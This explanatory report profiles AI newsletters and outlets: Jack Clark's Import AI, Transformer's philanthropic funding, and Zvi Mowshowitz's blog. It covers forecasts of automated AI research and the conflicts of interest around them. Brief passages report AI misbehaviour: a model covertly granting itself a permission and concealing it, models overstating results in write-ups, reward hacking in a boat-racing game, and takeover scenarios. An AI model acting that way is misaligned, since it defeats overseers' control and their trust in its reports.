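# Four outlets on AI and the people who run them: Import AI, Transformer, Don't Worry About the Vase and The Information

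## Jack Clark's Import AI: a newsletter written from inside a frontier lab

Import AI, Transformer, Don't Worry About the Vase and The Information cover artificial intelligence for people who work on it, regulate it or invest in it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes Import AI, a weekly newsletter. Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer, a newsroom funded by philanthropic grants. Zvi Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a reader-funded blog. Jessica Lessin founded and leads The Information, a commercial news company.

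A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to radically reshape society. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available, and many of its members and donors prioritize reducing risks from AI.

People who follow AI disagree about how fast it should develop. Some want to restrain it through mandatory safety tests, forced disclosure or a pause, because they think a system more capable than its makers could escape their control. Others want to accelerate it, arguing that regulation protects the largest companies, delays useful inventions and lets China take the lead. Clark, like many people, holds parts of both positions. He helps run a company that is building the technology quickly, and he says in public that he fears it.

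### From reporting on AI to building it

Clark has a degree in English literature and creative writing and started out at The Register, a British technology news site, where he covered data centres and the software that ties their computers together. He moved to Bloomberg in 2014 and left in August 2016, according to a Chinese profile, 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). Alistair Barr, an editor at Bloomberg, remembered Clark repeatedly asking to write about AI in 2015, when few others cared. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) admits that he became a worse journalist over time because he spent his days printing out and reading research papers.

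Clark joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its policy director. He was one of seven people who left in January 2021 to found Anthropic, as Lichtenberg recounts in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026). He also helped start the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on AI progress, and sat on the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024.

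Clark has been Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit since 11 March 2026, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). Older pages give his title as Head of Policy. In his new role he runs the Anthropic Institute, which combines three of the company's research teams. Anthropic says the institute's goal is to tell the world what the company learns while building frontier systems. One question it has set the institute is who should know if AI systems begin to improve themselves. AI self-improvement is also the main subject of Clark's newsletter in 2026, so the newsletter, which he writes as a hobby, now overlaps closely with his job.

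### What an issue contains

In *Import AI 458*, the text of a lecture at Oxford, Clark (2026) calls the newsletter a hobby and describes a routine now in its tenth year. He reads research papers until he feels he understands them, summarizes each with a note on why it matters, and adds a short piece of fiction.

Issue 457, from May 2026, is a typical one. It opens with fast16, a computer virus some twenty years old that researchers at the security firm SentinelOne analyzed. The virus looks for engineering and physics software and alters its calculations so that computers across a whole facility produce the same wrong answers. Under the heading "Why this matters", Clark goes well beyond the researchers' findings and speculates that a superintelligence might sabotage the science of potential rivals in the same way. The next item concerns Muon, an optimizer, which is a procedure that adjusts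 a model's internal numbers during training. Tilde Research found that under Muon more than a quarter of the neurons in some layers are effectively dead by step 500, and it built a replacement called Aurora. Clark notes that researchers have tried for years to beat the standard optimizer, AdamW, and he thinks it is unclear whether Aurora will. The issue then covers a position paper on AI that helps people live well and a test of coding agents that tune the training of other models.

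The summaries stay close to the papers, quote them at length and give the numbers, so a reader can check them. The comments are opinion, and they tend to lean one way. In *Import AI 476*, Clark (2026) covers a test of visual reasoning on which people score 93.1 and the best AI system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scores 53.6. He reports the gap as a shortcoming, but writes that it is more interesting how well general models already do at tasks that many people expected to need a different kind of system.

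Clark explores the same ideas in his fiction, which he calls Tech Tales. In "As I Lay Dreaming", at the end of issue 458, parents place a dying daughter in suspended sleep, and years later AI systems cure and wake her. After the story, Clark lists what inspired it.

Clark also uses AI to help produce the newsletter. For his May essay on automated research, he had an AI system pull every relevant item from the newsletter's archive, with references. He then asked it for graphs, and some of them led him to papers he had never seen. He concedes that AI could now produce the whole newsletter, but says he keeps writing it because the habit helps his own judgement.

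Clark posts issues on his own site, where anyone can read them. On the newsletter's Substack, he also offers a paid tier, which he calls an experiment, with the right to comment and early access to special essays. He claims 70,000 readers a week in *About*, an undated biography. That page still carries his old job title, so the count is probably old too. A figure of over 100,000 dates from 2026, but neither number shows who the readers are.

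### "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear"

Issue 431, from October 2025, contains a speech Clark gave at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. It begins with a child who fears that the shapes in a dark bedroom are creatures, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark argues that with AI, the light comes on and the creatures are real, and that people who insist AI is only a tool are trying to turn the light off again.

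He uses the word "creature" because of how developers make these systems. They set up the right conditions, and something grows that they could not have designed piece by piece. He argues that each larger system is more capable and shows more signs of being aware of what it is. He cites a jump in signs of situational awareness reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released the month before. A system card is the document in which a lab reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and known faults.

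Such systems also pursue goals that their makers did not intend. Clark's example dates from December 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described an OpenAI program that learned to play a boat-racing video game. The program earned points for hitting targets on the course, so instead of finishing the race it drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, and hit the same target over and over. Clark argues that a chatbot that tries to satisfy a vague measure of helpfulness has the same problem. Finally, AI systems now write parts of the code for their successors, and Clark cannot rule out that a future one will want a say in how people design it.

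The creature metaphor probably did more for the reception of Clark's speech than for its reasoning. Clark says that nothing in his argument depends on whether AI is conscious. Without that question, he is claiming that the systems are powerful, hard to explain and hard to predict, and someone who calls AI a tool could accept most of that. The boat supports the claim about unintended goals very well, even though it had no awareness.

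Clark ends with a milder policy proposal. He wants the public to force AI companies to publish what they know about jobs, mental health and misbehaving models, and he wants the companies to listen more to unions, churches and social groups.

Mowshowitz praised the speech, but David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, attacked it. In a post on X, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company bends regulation to serve its own interests, for example by seeking rules that burden its rivals. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that in his view hurt startups. About a week later, Amodei replied in a public statement, stressing his company's agreements with the administration. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California transparency law that Anthropic had backed, exempts companies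 with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic as one of the good guys.

The exemption answers the complaint about startups well, but it is weaker against the general charge, because a lab with a large policy staff can comply with disclosure rules more easily than a rival that has only just crossed the threshold. But Clark was writing about the burning boat four years before Anthropic existed, so it is hard to believe that the company invented the fear for commercial use.

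### The 60% forecast

In the speech, Clark spent a few paragraphs on AI that helps build its successor. By May 2026 the idea filled a whole issue. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) puts the chance of fully automated AI research at about 60% by the end of 2028, and says he would put it at 30% for 2027. By fully automated research he means that a frontier model trains its own successor with no person involved, also called recursive self-improvement.

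He builds the forecast from public results, and warns that every benchmark has flaws and that only the joint trend should count. The main ones are these:

| Test | Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real software problems | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| METR time horizon | Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time | About 30 seconds (2022) | About 12 hours (2026) |
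| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | About 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training test | Speed up the training of a small model | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Fine-tune small models | No earlier result | 25–28%, against 51% for human teams (April 2026) |

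Making a better model takes engineering and research. Clark bases his forecast partly on the scores, which suggest to him that AI can already do much of the engineering, perhaps all of it. Many research chores, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a person a few hours, which is now within the time horizon that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has measured. He also argues that progress in AI comes more from routine work than from genius: researchers scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale it up again. An AI with little originality could therefore still advance the field, though more slowly than an inventive one. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars behind them are trying to make this happen.

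Clark acknowledges that originality is the weakest part of his case for automated research. When mathematicians tried a Google model on about 700 open problems, they got 13 solutions and thought one of them was interesting. Clark gives automated research only a 30% chance for 2027 because he doubts AI's creativity. He is unusually clear about what would prove him wrong. If automated research hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the present approach to AI has some fundamental deficiency.

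The benchmarks deserve more suspicion than he gives them. OpenAI had declared in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, the standard version of the first test in the table, had lost its value (Epoch AI, "SWE-bench Verified", September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct answers. On PostTrainBench, the test closest to real AI research, AI reached only about half the human result.

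Clark also explains why the forecast worries him. Suppose a method for keeping AI aligned with human intentions is 99.9% accurate, and each generation of AI trains the next. After *n* generations, the accuracy is 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. The calculation assumes that every error passes on to the next generation and that none is ever repaired. It also doesn't define "accuracy" for a system's values. It illustrates how small errors compound and should not be read as an estimate.

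Two pieces of evidence since May point in different directions. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", an experiment in which two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The experiment covers only one task, but it directly tests what Clark thought was missing.

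In November METR published a report on the acceleration of AI research, and forecasters began to revise their dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and calls for a pause. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics. Changes of mind, even by well-informed people, are weaker evidence than a measured failure. But the two findings can both hold, because AI can greatly speed up researchers long before it can replace them. Clark's forecast is about replacement, and the direct evidence for that does not yet support his 60%.

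He has stood by it. In the Oxford lecture on 20 May, he predicted that AI systems would design their own successors by December 2028, and that a team of people and AI would make a Nobel-winning discovery as early as April 2027. He also said that a slower pace would probably be good if the world could coordinate one. Without such an agreement, he sees companies and countries locked in a race.

### The singularity, announced to bankers

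On 17 October 2026 Clark gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok, and published it in *Import AI 477* (2026). He told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers that the singularity had begun. He uses the word for a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up.

His evidence is that AI has moved from coding into science. Researchers at Anthropic produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. People have used AI systems to propose solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, and Clark says the core insight came from the AI in many cases. Biologists have used AI to design viruses from scratch, and AI can operate laboratory equipment remotely. The world has about ten million researchers today, and Clark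 imagines a billion virtual ones.

The mathematics partly resolves a doubt Clark had in May, when he could point to only one interesting solution. But "singularity" is still a stronger word than his examples support. He takes it from the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence, including the creation of still more intelligent machines. Most of Clark's examples involve AI working for human scientists, and code is a measure of activity more than of discovery. He is more careful in his introduction to the printed text, where he refers to the "early stages", than in the lecture.

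His tone had changed too. He had told fellow insiders in Berkeley to be afraid, but in Bangkok he chose to talk mostly about benefits and how to share them, and promised to write about the risks in later issues. The policy he asks for has hardly changed. In *Bangkok*, an interview for the IMF's magazine, Bhatt asked him whether AI companies should face mandatory regulation. Clark answered that they should have to disclose how they test their systems and keep them from being stolen or escaping, and that governments could base more specific rules on what they learn.

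### Narrator, agent and translator

Clark introduces the lecture by calling himself a narrator of what is happening in AI, a principal agent behind it, and a translator between communities. He adds that he tries to be clear about his own culpability.

Clark has a great deal of money at stake in Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that the ownership table in the company's October 2026 share offering filing lists 242,271,840 shares for Clark, and estimates that this is about 1.4% of the company. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, values each founder's remaining stake at about $20 billion and reports that each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. All seven founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to philanthropy. The pledge is not legally binding, and a founder who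 honours it would still keep about $4 billion at that valuation. Clark also has power over the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company whose only initial members are the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

Clark's forecasts and Anthropic's plans both concern recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that it is the core of the company's business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also finds that the filing plays down the danger. Clark's newsletter emphasizes the danger, so it is hard to tell which way any bias runs. If he persuades readers that AI will soon build itself, they have a reason to buy Anthropic's shares and also a reason to want the government to restrain Anthropic.

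Clark is inconsistent about disclosing his tie to Anthropic. The newsletter's Substack page names him as a co-founder, and he mentions the tie in all three speeches, but he leaves it out of the forecast essay, where it matters most. Two pieces of evidence in that essay are Anthropic's own results, the training test and an experiment in which AI agents did safety research, and Clark writes about the company in the third person, as he does about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A newcomer who read only that issue would not learn that he owns part of Anthropic. The coverage itself is not promotional. Clark notes, for instance, that the safety experiment was small and that its result did not carry over to a production model.

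Sacks had accused Anthropic of spreading fear for profit. In November 2026, AI safety advocates attacked the company too. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

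## Shakeel Hashim's Transformer: a policy newsroom funded by philanthropy

Shakeel Hashim's staff at Transformer may not own individual shares in any company they cover, whereas Jack Clark owns part of the company he works for. Most of Transformer's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker and large funder of work on AI risk, so doubts about its independence concern its donors' beliefs rather than any gain to its editor.

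### From a private email to a newsroom

Hashim worked as a journalist and editor at The Economist, the technology site Protocol and the financial publisher Finimize. He has reported on people who worry about AI and has also worked for them, as head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism and as a communications adviser to many AI safety organizations.

For about a year, Hashim sent a private weekly summary of AI news to hundreds of people in government, academia and nonprofits. He opened it to the public in 2024, during a residency at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for reporting on AI. In his launch note for Transformer, he promised policymakers a quick digest focused on AI safety. He published four articles alongside the note, including one on Meta's lobbyists and one on safety-minded staff leaving OpenAI. He also disclosed his old job and his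 funding, and admitted that "the potential for bias is there".

Hashim explained his aims to Filan in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, an interview recorded around the time of the 2024 US election. The digest gives most items a single sentence and a link. In his longer articles, he wanted to write down arguments that people in AI policy knew from conversation but had rarely put simply in print. One example was the case for compute thresholds, which are rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He thought most journalists did not believe that AI could soon, or perhaps ever, do nearly everything a person can. He called their scepticism justified, because technologists have often promised to change the world and failed. But he wanted reporters to work out what would happen to the economy and to politics if the labs were right.

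Transformer had a little over 6,000 subscribers when it relaunched as a newsroom in September 2025. Its publisher, the Tarbell Center, hoped for more than 40,000, according to the center's fundraising page. By 9 April 2026, when Transformer advertised for a head of audience, it had over 11,000 subscribers, nearly double the September figure. Hashim's goal for the end of the year was 20,000, half the number Tarbell had given donors. Transformer was also running a continuing campaign of paid LinkedIn advertisements, according to the advert, which probably explains some of the growth.

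In October 2026 Transformer listed six staff. Jasper Jackson, formerly of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, is managing editor under Hashim. Veronica Irwin reports on policy in Washington, and Celia Ford, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, covers research and policy. Jamie Condliffe, a former DealBook editor at the New York Times, runs the opinion section, and Oliver Kemp is head of audience. Only Hashim's biography includes a job at an effective altruism organization.

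### A "non-negligible" chance

According to Transformer's published editorial position, its editors believe there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is on the cusp of transformative AI, and a chance that such technology could pose significant society-wide risks. They do not claim to know how likely any of this is or when it might happen, but they think the chances over the coming decades are big enough to take seriously.

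Many people who reject Clark's 60% forecast could agree with that. Transformer often makes stronger claims in its journalism. Hashim wrote at the launch that he firmly believes AI is a very big deal and needs regulation, and on 13 March 2026 Transformer ran its weekly briefing under the headline "The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion". Tarbell was also more definite when it told donors in 2025 that advanced AI could arrive in 5 to 20 years.

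Hashim's views on China are clearest in *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, a Transformer article from July 2026. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, had announced a model called Kimi K3 and planned to release its weights, the internal numbers that let anyone run and modify a model. Axios reported that it had "erased America's AI lead". Hashim argued that Washington should stay calm. Moonshot admitted that K3 was behind the best models, so it probably lacked dangerous hacking skills, and a country that is behind can gain influence, and loses little, by giving such a model away. Hashim expected Chinese models to reach a dangerous level within about six months. After that, he argued, Chinese companies would probably stop releasing the weights of their best models, because an open model with advanced hacking skills would endanger China's networks too.

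He concluded that the United States does not need to push open models further. He argued that in the meantime it should slow China down by enforcing export controls on chips and cracking down on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. His ultimate goal is an agreement between the two governments to keep certain capabilities from spreading widely.

The six-month estimate has some support. The same issue reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found open-weight models to be four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, though the institute had not included K3. The step from export controls to an agreement is weaker, because a government may not want to negotiate with a rival that is trying to hold it back. Hashim answers only that a deal will be hard and that the two sides agree more than they admit.

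Some of the measures he wanted were already in Congress. Transformer relayed reports that the Senate would include three bills on chip exports to China in its version of the annual defence policy bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Hashim thought measures like these would slow Chinese development further. Representative Gregory Meeks was unhappy with the Senate's text of the AI Overwatch Act because it gave Congress no veto over export licences for chips.

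### Reporting on the lobbyists

Much of Transformer's original reporting covers the money and organizations behind AI policy. In January 2026 Hashim investigated American Resolve, a technology nonprofit created by the political consultancy Targeted Victory. He found that American Resolve was sending most of its money to Targeted Victory, and Transformer's *Policy* page describes the nonprofit as an apparent channel for funding the consultancy.

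In March Irwin found that Build American AI, a group promoting its list of more than 500,000 supporters, had spent at least half a million dollars on ads to build the list, or about a dollar a name. People who sign up after seeing an ad may still mean it, and Transformer buys ads to find readers too. But Irwin's figure helps correct politicians who mistake such a list for a spontaneous movement.

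Transformer also obtains documents and reports on officials' plans before they are public, which suggests it has good sources in government. On 19 November 2025 it published a draft executive order by President Trump that would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Trump signed an order the following month. On 11 December it reported, citing unnamed sources, that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wanted to replace the entire text of the state's RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, with the wording of California's SB 53.

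### From Coefficient Giving to Transformer

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, began by managing the fortunes of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds the Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer and pays for journalism elsewhere.

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022. Its best-known programme places reporters in other newsrooms. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page describes three months of training followed by nine months at a host outlet, with a salary of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Bloomberg, Time, The Guardian and The Information have taken fellows. Tarbell also makes grants for single reporting projects and supports senior writers through residencies like Hashim's.

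Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, lists 17 grants to Tarbell between 2022 and 2026, worth $25,993,457 in all:

| Funder | Grants | Share of total | Amount (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 5 | 89% | $23.1 million |
| Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | 3 | 8% | $2.1 million |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 1 | 2% | $593,000 |
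| Future of Life Institute | 1 | Under 1% | $150,000 |
| Other individual donors | 7 | Under 1% | $39,000 |

The database's $23.1 million total is less certain than a figure given to the dollar suggests. Good Ventures' *Training for Good*, a page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, records $999,000 in September 2023 for the fellowship and for the running costs of Training for Good, a charity that Crosson had co-founded. Open Philanthropy lists $575,000 for what appears to be the same grant, so the funder seems to have raised the amount later. That grant is less than a twentieth of the total. The database also omits several donors named in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. It still counts $28,650 that Tarbell returned in September 2026 because it objected to one of Manifund's hires.

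The total is therefore an estimate, and it covers all of Tarbell's work, not just Transformer. It is more certain that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder, because Transformer says so itself.

According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, last updated in September 2025, funders take no part in choosing stories and do not see or influence what reporters write. When a story covers a funder or quotes someone who works for one, Transformer discloses the connection. It takes no advertising or sponsorship and does not sell opinion pieces. Staff may own broad index funds, but not AI funds or individual shares in companies that Transformer covers. Freelancers may own such shares but must tell their editor about any conflict. A reporter whose spouse works at an AI company may not cover that company.

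The rules deal well with bribery and share prices. They are weaker on friendships, which Transformer does not disclose, even though AI safety is a small field where many people know each other. Transformer also declares itself independent of Tarbell, yet Hashim sits on Tarbell's leadership team. No rule can remove the pressure of relying on one dominant funder, because the newsroom would be in trouble if that funder lost interest.

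### OpenAI complains to NBC

The public argument about Tarbell's money has focused more on its fellows than on Transformer. In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticized it. Tani (2025) revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately that Tarbell had paid the reporter, and that some of Tarbell's money came from the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

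OpenAI had a fair point, because readers should know when the subject of a story helps to pay its writer, and NBC should have told them from the start. But the institute's $150,000 is less than 1% of the money in Manifund's database, and Tani, the media editor of the news site Semafor, mentions no complaint about the facts. OpenAI declined to comment to him.

At about the same time, the conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made a broader case, tracing Tarbell's main donors to the effective altruism movement. It reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the subjects they covered most. There were 16 fellows that year, up from seven the year before. The Examiner also noted that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing large layoffs, so outside money can keep one kind of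 reporter employed while others lose their jobs.

Crosson replied that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy, and that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He told Tani that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications and a former executive editor of Time, said the funder is not involved in coverage decisions. She said it believes AI has enormous potential but could also pose unprecedented risks, and called that view common sense.

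The critics are right that the donors share an outlook, and Tarbell's own fundraising supports them. In it, Tarbell lists journalists' scepticism about transformative AI among the problems it wants to solve, and says it wants newsrooms to cover AI with at least as much urgency as climate change. Tarbell says it hires on ability, not ideology, but given that aim, it is paying for more attention to a subject its donors care about.

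Saying that donors decide what the stories conclude is a much bigger step. To show that, the Examiner would need an instruction from a donor, a killed story, or at least a comparison with other reporters on the same beat, and it offers none of these. Its list of suspicious topics includes deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres, which AI reporters everywhere cover. It also notes that negative headlines attract more readers, which could explain the gloomy tone without any donor influence.

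People who deal with the fellows have given mixed reviews. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher interviewed by several of them, wrote on Tarbell's fundraising page that their articles have far fewer factual errors than average and that they often ask critical questions. He recommended a $10,000 donation, so he is hardly neutral, but a source is well placed to spot errors about his own work. Mowshowitz, in a November 2025 guide for donors that Manifund's database quotes, was unsure that AI journalism needed more investment, but he would have been content to see Tarbell get more funding.

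Tani himself credits the fellows with real scoops, some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But he thinks editors should hesitate before taking in reporters paid by an organization with an ideological point of view, at a time when few people trust the media. Semafor had taken a fellow itself, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing anything. An expert on ethics in nonprofit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

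Tarbell responded to the criticism by growing. In October 2026 it pledged at least $10 million to newsrooms and media ventures by the end of 2027, up from a $500,000 pilot planned a year earlier. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. The first grants are $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton in partnership with NPR, and $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists priorities including AI's effect on jobs, its transformative potential, and investigations of frontier labs and lobbying. Recipients make all editorial decisions.

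*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Crosson describes two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell names everyone who gives it more than $10,000, but it asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support without requiring them to. After the NBC episode, requiring disclosure would have been wiser. Abu-Fadel also notes that OpenAI funds journalism projects, including AI fellowships run by the Lenfest Institute, so the company can hardly object to the practice in principle.

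### Covering its own side

Coefficient Giving has ties to Anthropic, so coverage of Anthropic is a useful test of Transformer's independence. In April 2026 Ford reported that an early version of Claude Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model, had inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it should not have had, then hidden what it had done and called the clean-up innocent tidying. The story is unflattering to Anthropic, but donors who fear AI would want people to read it, so it is weak evidence of whether Transformer would publish something they disliked.

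Ford's "Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?", from 12 March 2026, is about new wealth that could send large sums to nonprofits aligned with effective altruism. Tarbell is close enough to that world to benefit, which makes the subject harder to cover, but Ford still treats it as disputed whether the money would do good.

The July issue with the Kimi K3 article is similarly open. It reports that Anthropic staff gave over $3.1 million in total to Public First, a political group that supports AI safety, including $1 million from Dario Amodei and $400,000 from the researcher Jan Leike. It also quotes the policy writer Anton Leicht, who warned that newly rich lab employees would find too little variety among the safety groups asking for their money. Leicht's complaint is about how to spend money on AI safety well, and the issue includes no argument that the cause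 doesn't deserve billions at all.

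## Zvi Mowshowitz's Don't Worry About the Vase: a weekly survey by a declared pessimist

Zvi Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase himself, with funding from anonymous donors. Transformer, by contrast, names its main funder and publishes rules for its staff. Mowshowitz believes that AI more capable than people will, by default, kill everyone or take control of the future away from humans.

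### From card games to AI

Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, then became a trader and tried to start several businesses. According to Yespress' *Zvi Mowshowitz*, an unsigned and undated profile, he entered the game's Hall of Fame in 2007, worked at the trading firm Jane Street and was chief executive of a company called MetaMed. In *Monthly Roundup #48* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he attributes part of his success as a trader to never making bad trades out of boredom.

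Mowshowitz described the blog's origins in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, a podcast interview from about mid-2023. He first thought hard about AI when he read a debate between the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself so fast that it surpasses people almost at once. He expected a bad outcome but left the problem to others because he thought his mathematics was too weak for the research of the time. In 2020 he started writing about COVID because explaining something to others forces him to check his sources. When the pandemic faded, he joked on Twitter that weekly AI posts would replace the weekly COVID posts. His readers asked him to go ahead, and he has since written more than 10,000 words in a typical week.

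Mowshowitz also founded Balsa Research, a small policy group that wants to repeal the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American-built, American-owned and American-crewed vessels. According to *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Balsa usually brings in about $100,000 a year but raised $280,000 in 2025. It hired its first full-time maritime analyst in May 2026. Mowshowitz keeps Balsa's work separate from AI, but he connects the two by arguing that people who see nothing good ahead won't fight to protect the future.

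### Issue 197

*AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 3 December, opens with a digest of the week. Three US government agencies and eight technology companies had urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning codes designed to resist quantum computers. Mowshowitz tells readers to upgrade now and puts off a full account until the situation is clearer. Summarizing his review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, he says he finds it more intelligent but in many ways less useful, and that he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. In a paper he discusses, the Center for AI Safety proposes that developers remove any traits that might give AI systems a claim to rights. The center shares his fear of AI, but he calls its approach "extremely terrible" and expects it to damage alignment and turn the systems into adversaries.

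A table of contents follows, with at least 20 headings. Everyday benefits come first, then everyday harms, then the risk of catastrophe. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" covers useful things people have done with AI, and "They Took Our Jobs" covers employment. Mowshowitz puts the sections he considers most important in bold so readers can skip the rest. One of the bold sections in issue 197 is "Quickly, There's No Time", which is also the title of his post on how forecasters reacted to METR's report.

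Much of the writing consists of quotations from other people and Mowshowitz's replies. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended a leaked draft bill on X in October. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mowshowitz quotes that defense a few paragraphs at a time and replies to each part. Readers can see what he is arguing against, but he shortens and tidies quotations, usually without marking the change, and advises readers to check the original where it matters.

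Mowshowitz gives big model releases their own series. In April 2026 he wrote three posts on Claude Mythos and, less than a week later, three on Claude Opus 4.7. He published something every weekday from 9 to 23 April.

He can keep up this pace because, as he told The Cognitive Revolution, he writes quickly; finding and digesting information takes him longer. At the time, he worked mainly from lists of accounts on Twitter, now X, with an RSS reader and a few forums as backup. He preferred transcripts to podcasts because he takes in speech slowly. He wrote every word himself because he had found language models very bad at summarizing his subjects.

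Mowshowitz's dependence on X is a weakness. He says his November roundup of news outside AI is shorter than usual partly because the people he follows have turned their attention elsewhere. His AI coverage must depend on them in the same way, so it is a good guide to what a well-informed crowd is discussing but is likely to miss whatever that crowd ignores.

Length is the more obvious complaint, and Mowshowitz partly agrees with it. He said in 2023 that he wouldn't read 10,000 dense words a week on most topics, however good they were. He writes for the few who will, and relies on them to pass shorter versions to everyone else. That may work inside a lab, where a colleague can ask questions, but a minister who gets a summary of a summary will probably miss the doubts that Mowshowitz took care to include.

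Writing quickly also makes the posts less accurate. Mowshowitz warns subscribers that he often corrects posts after sending them, so the version on the website is more reliable than the email. He can't fully check everything, and he isn't sure whether he makes too many errors or too few. Too few is possible because, as a trader might reason, a writer who never makes a mistake may be spending too long on checking.

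### Free to read, with anonymous backers

Every post is free. A paid subscription buys nothing extra, and Mowshowitz asks people to buy one only if they want to give him money and can afford it. He relies more on larger gifts from anonymous donors, whom he credits in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) with letting him write full time and mostly stop worrying about money. He describes their support as essentially unconditional and says they never try to influence his decisions.

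Readers have to take his word for that. The Tarbell Center names its larger donors, so its critics can trace the money. Nobody can trace Mowshowitz's funding or check whether a backer owns shares in a lab he reviews. But the arrangement also benefits him, because a writer with secure, unconditional money has little reason to chase readers or soften a judgement to keep a grant.

He also consults, at $1,000 an hour with a two-hour minimum, or $500 an hour for good causes and games. Clients can use those hours to commission a post, and his published terms include no rule about labelling these posts. He lets sources go off the record after they have spoken, which most journalists refuse, and tries to honour requests that he never mention someone. This makes it less risky for lab employees to talk to him, but it also lets them take back something the public ought to know.

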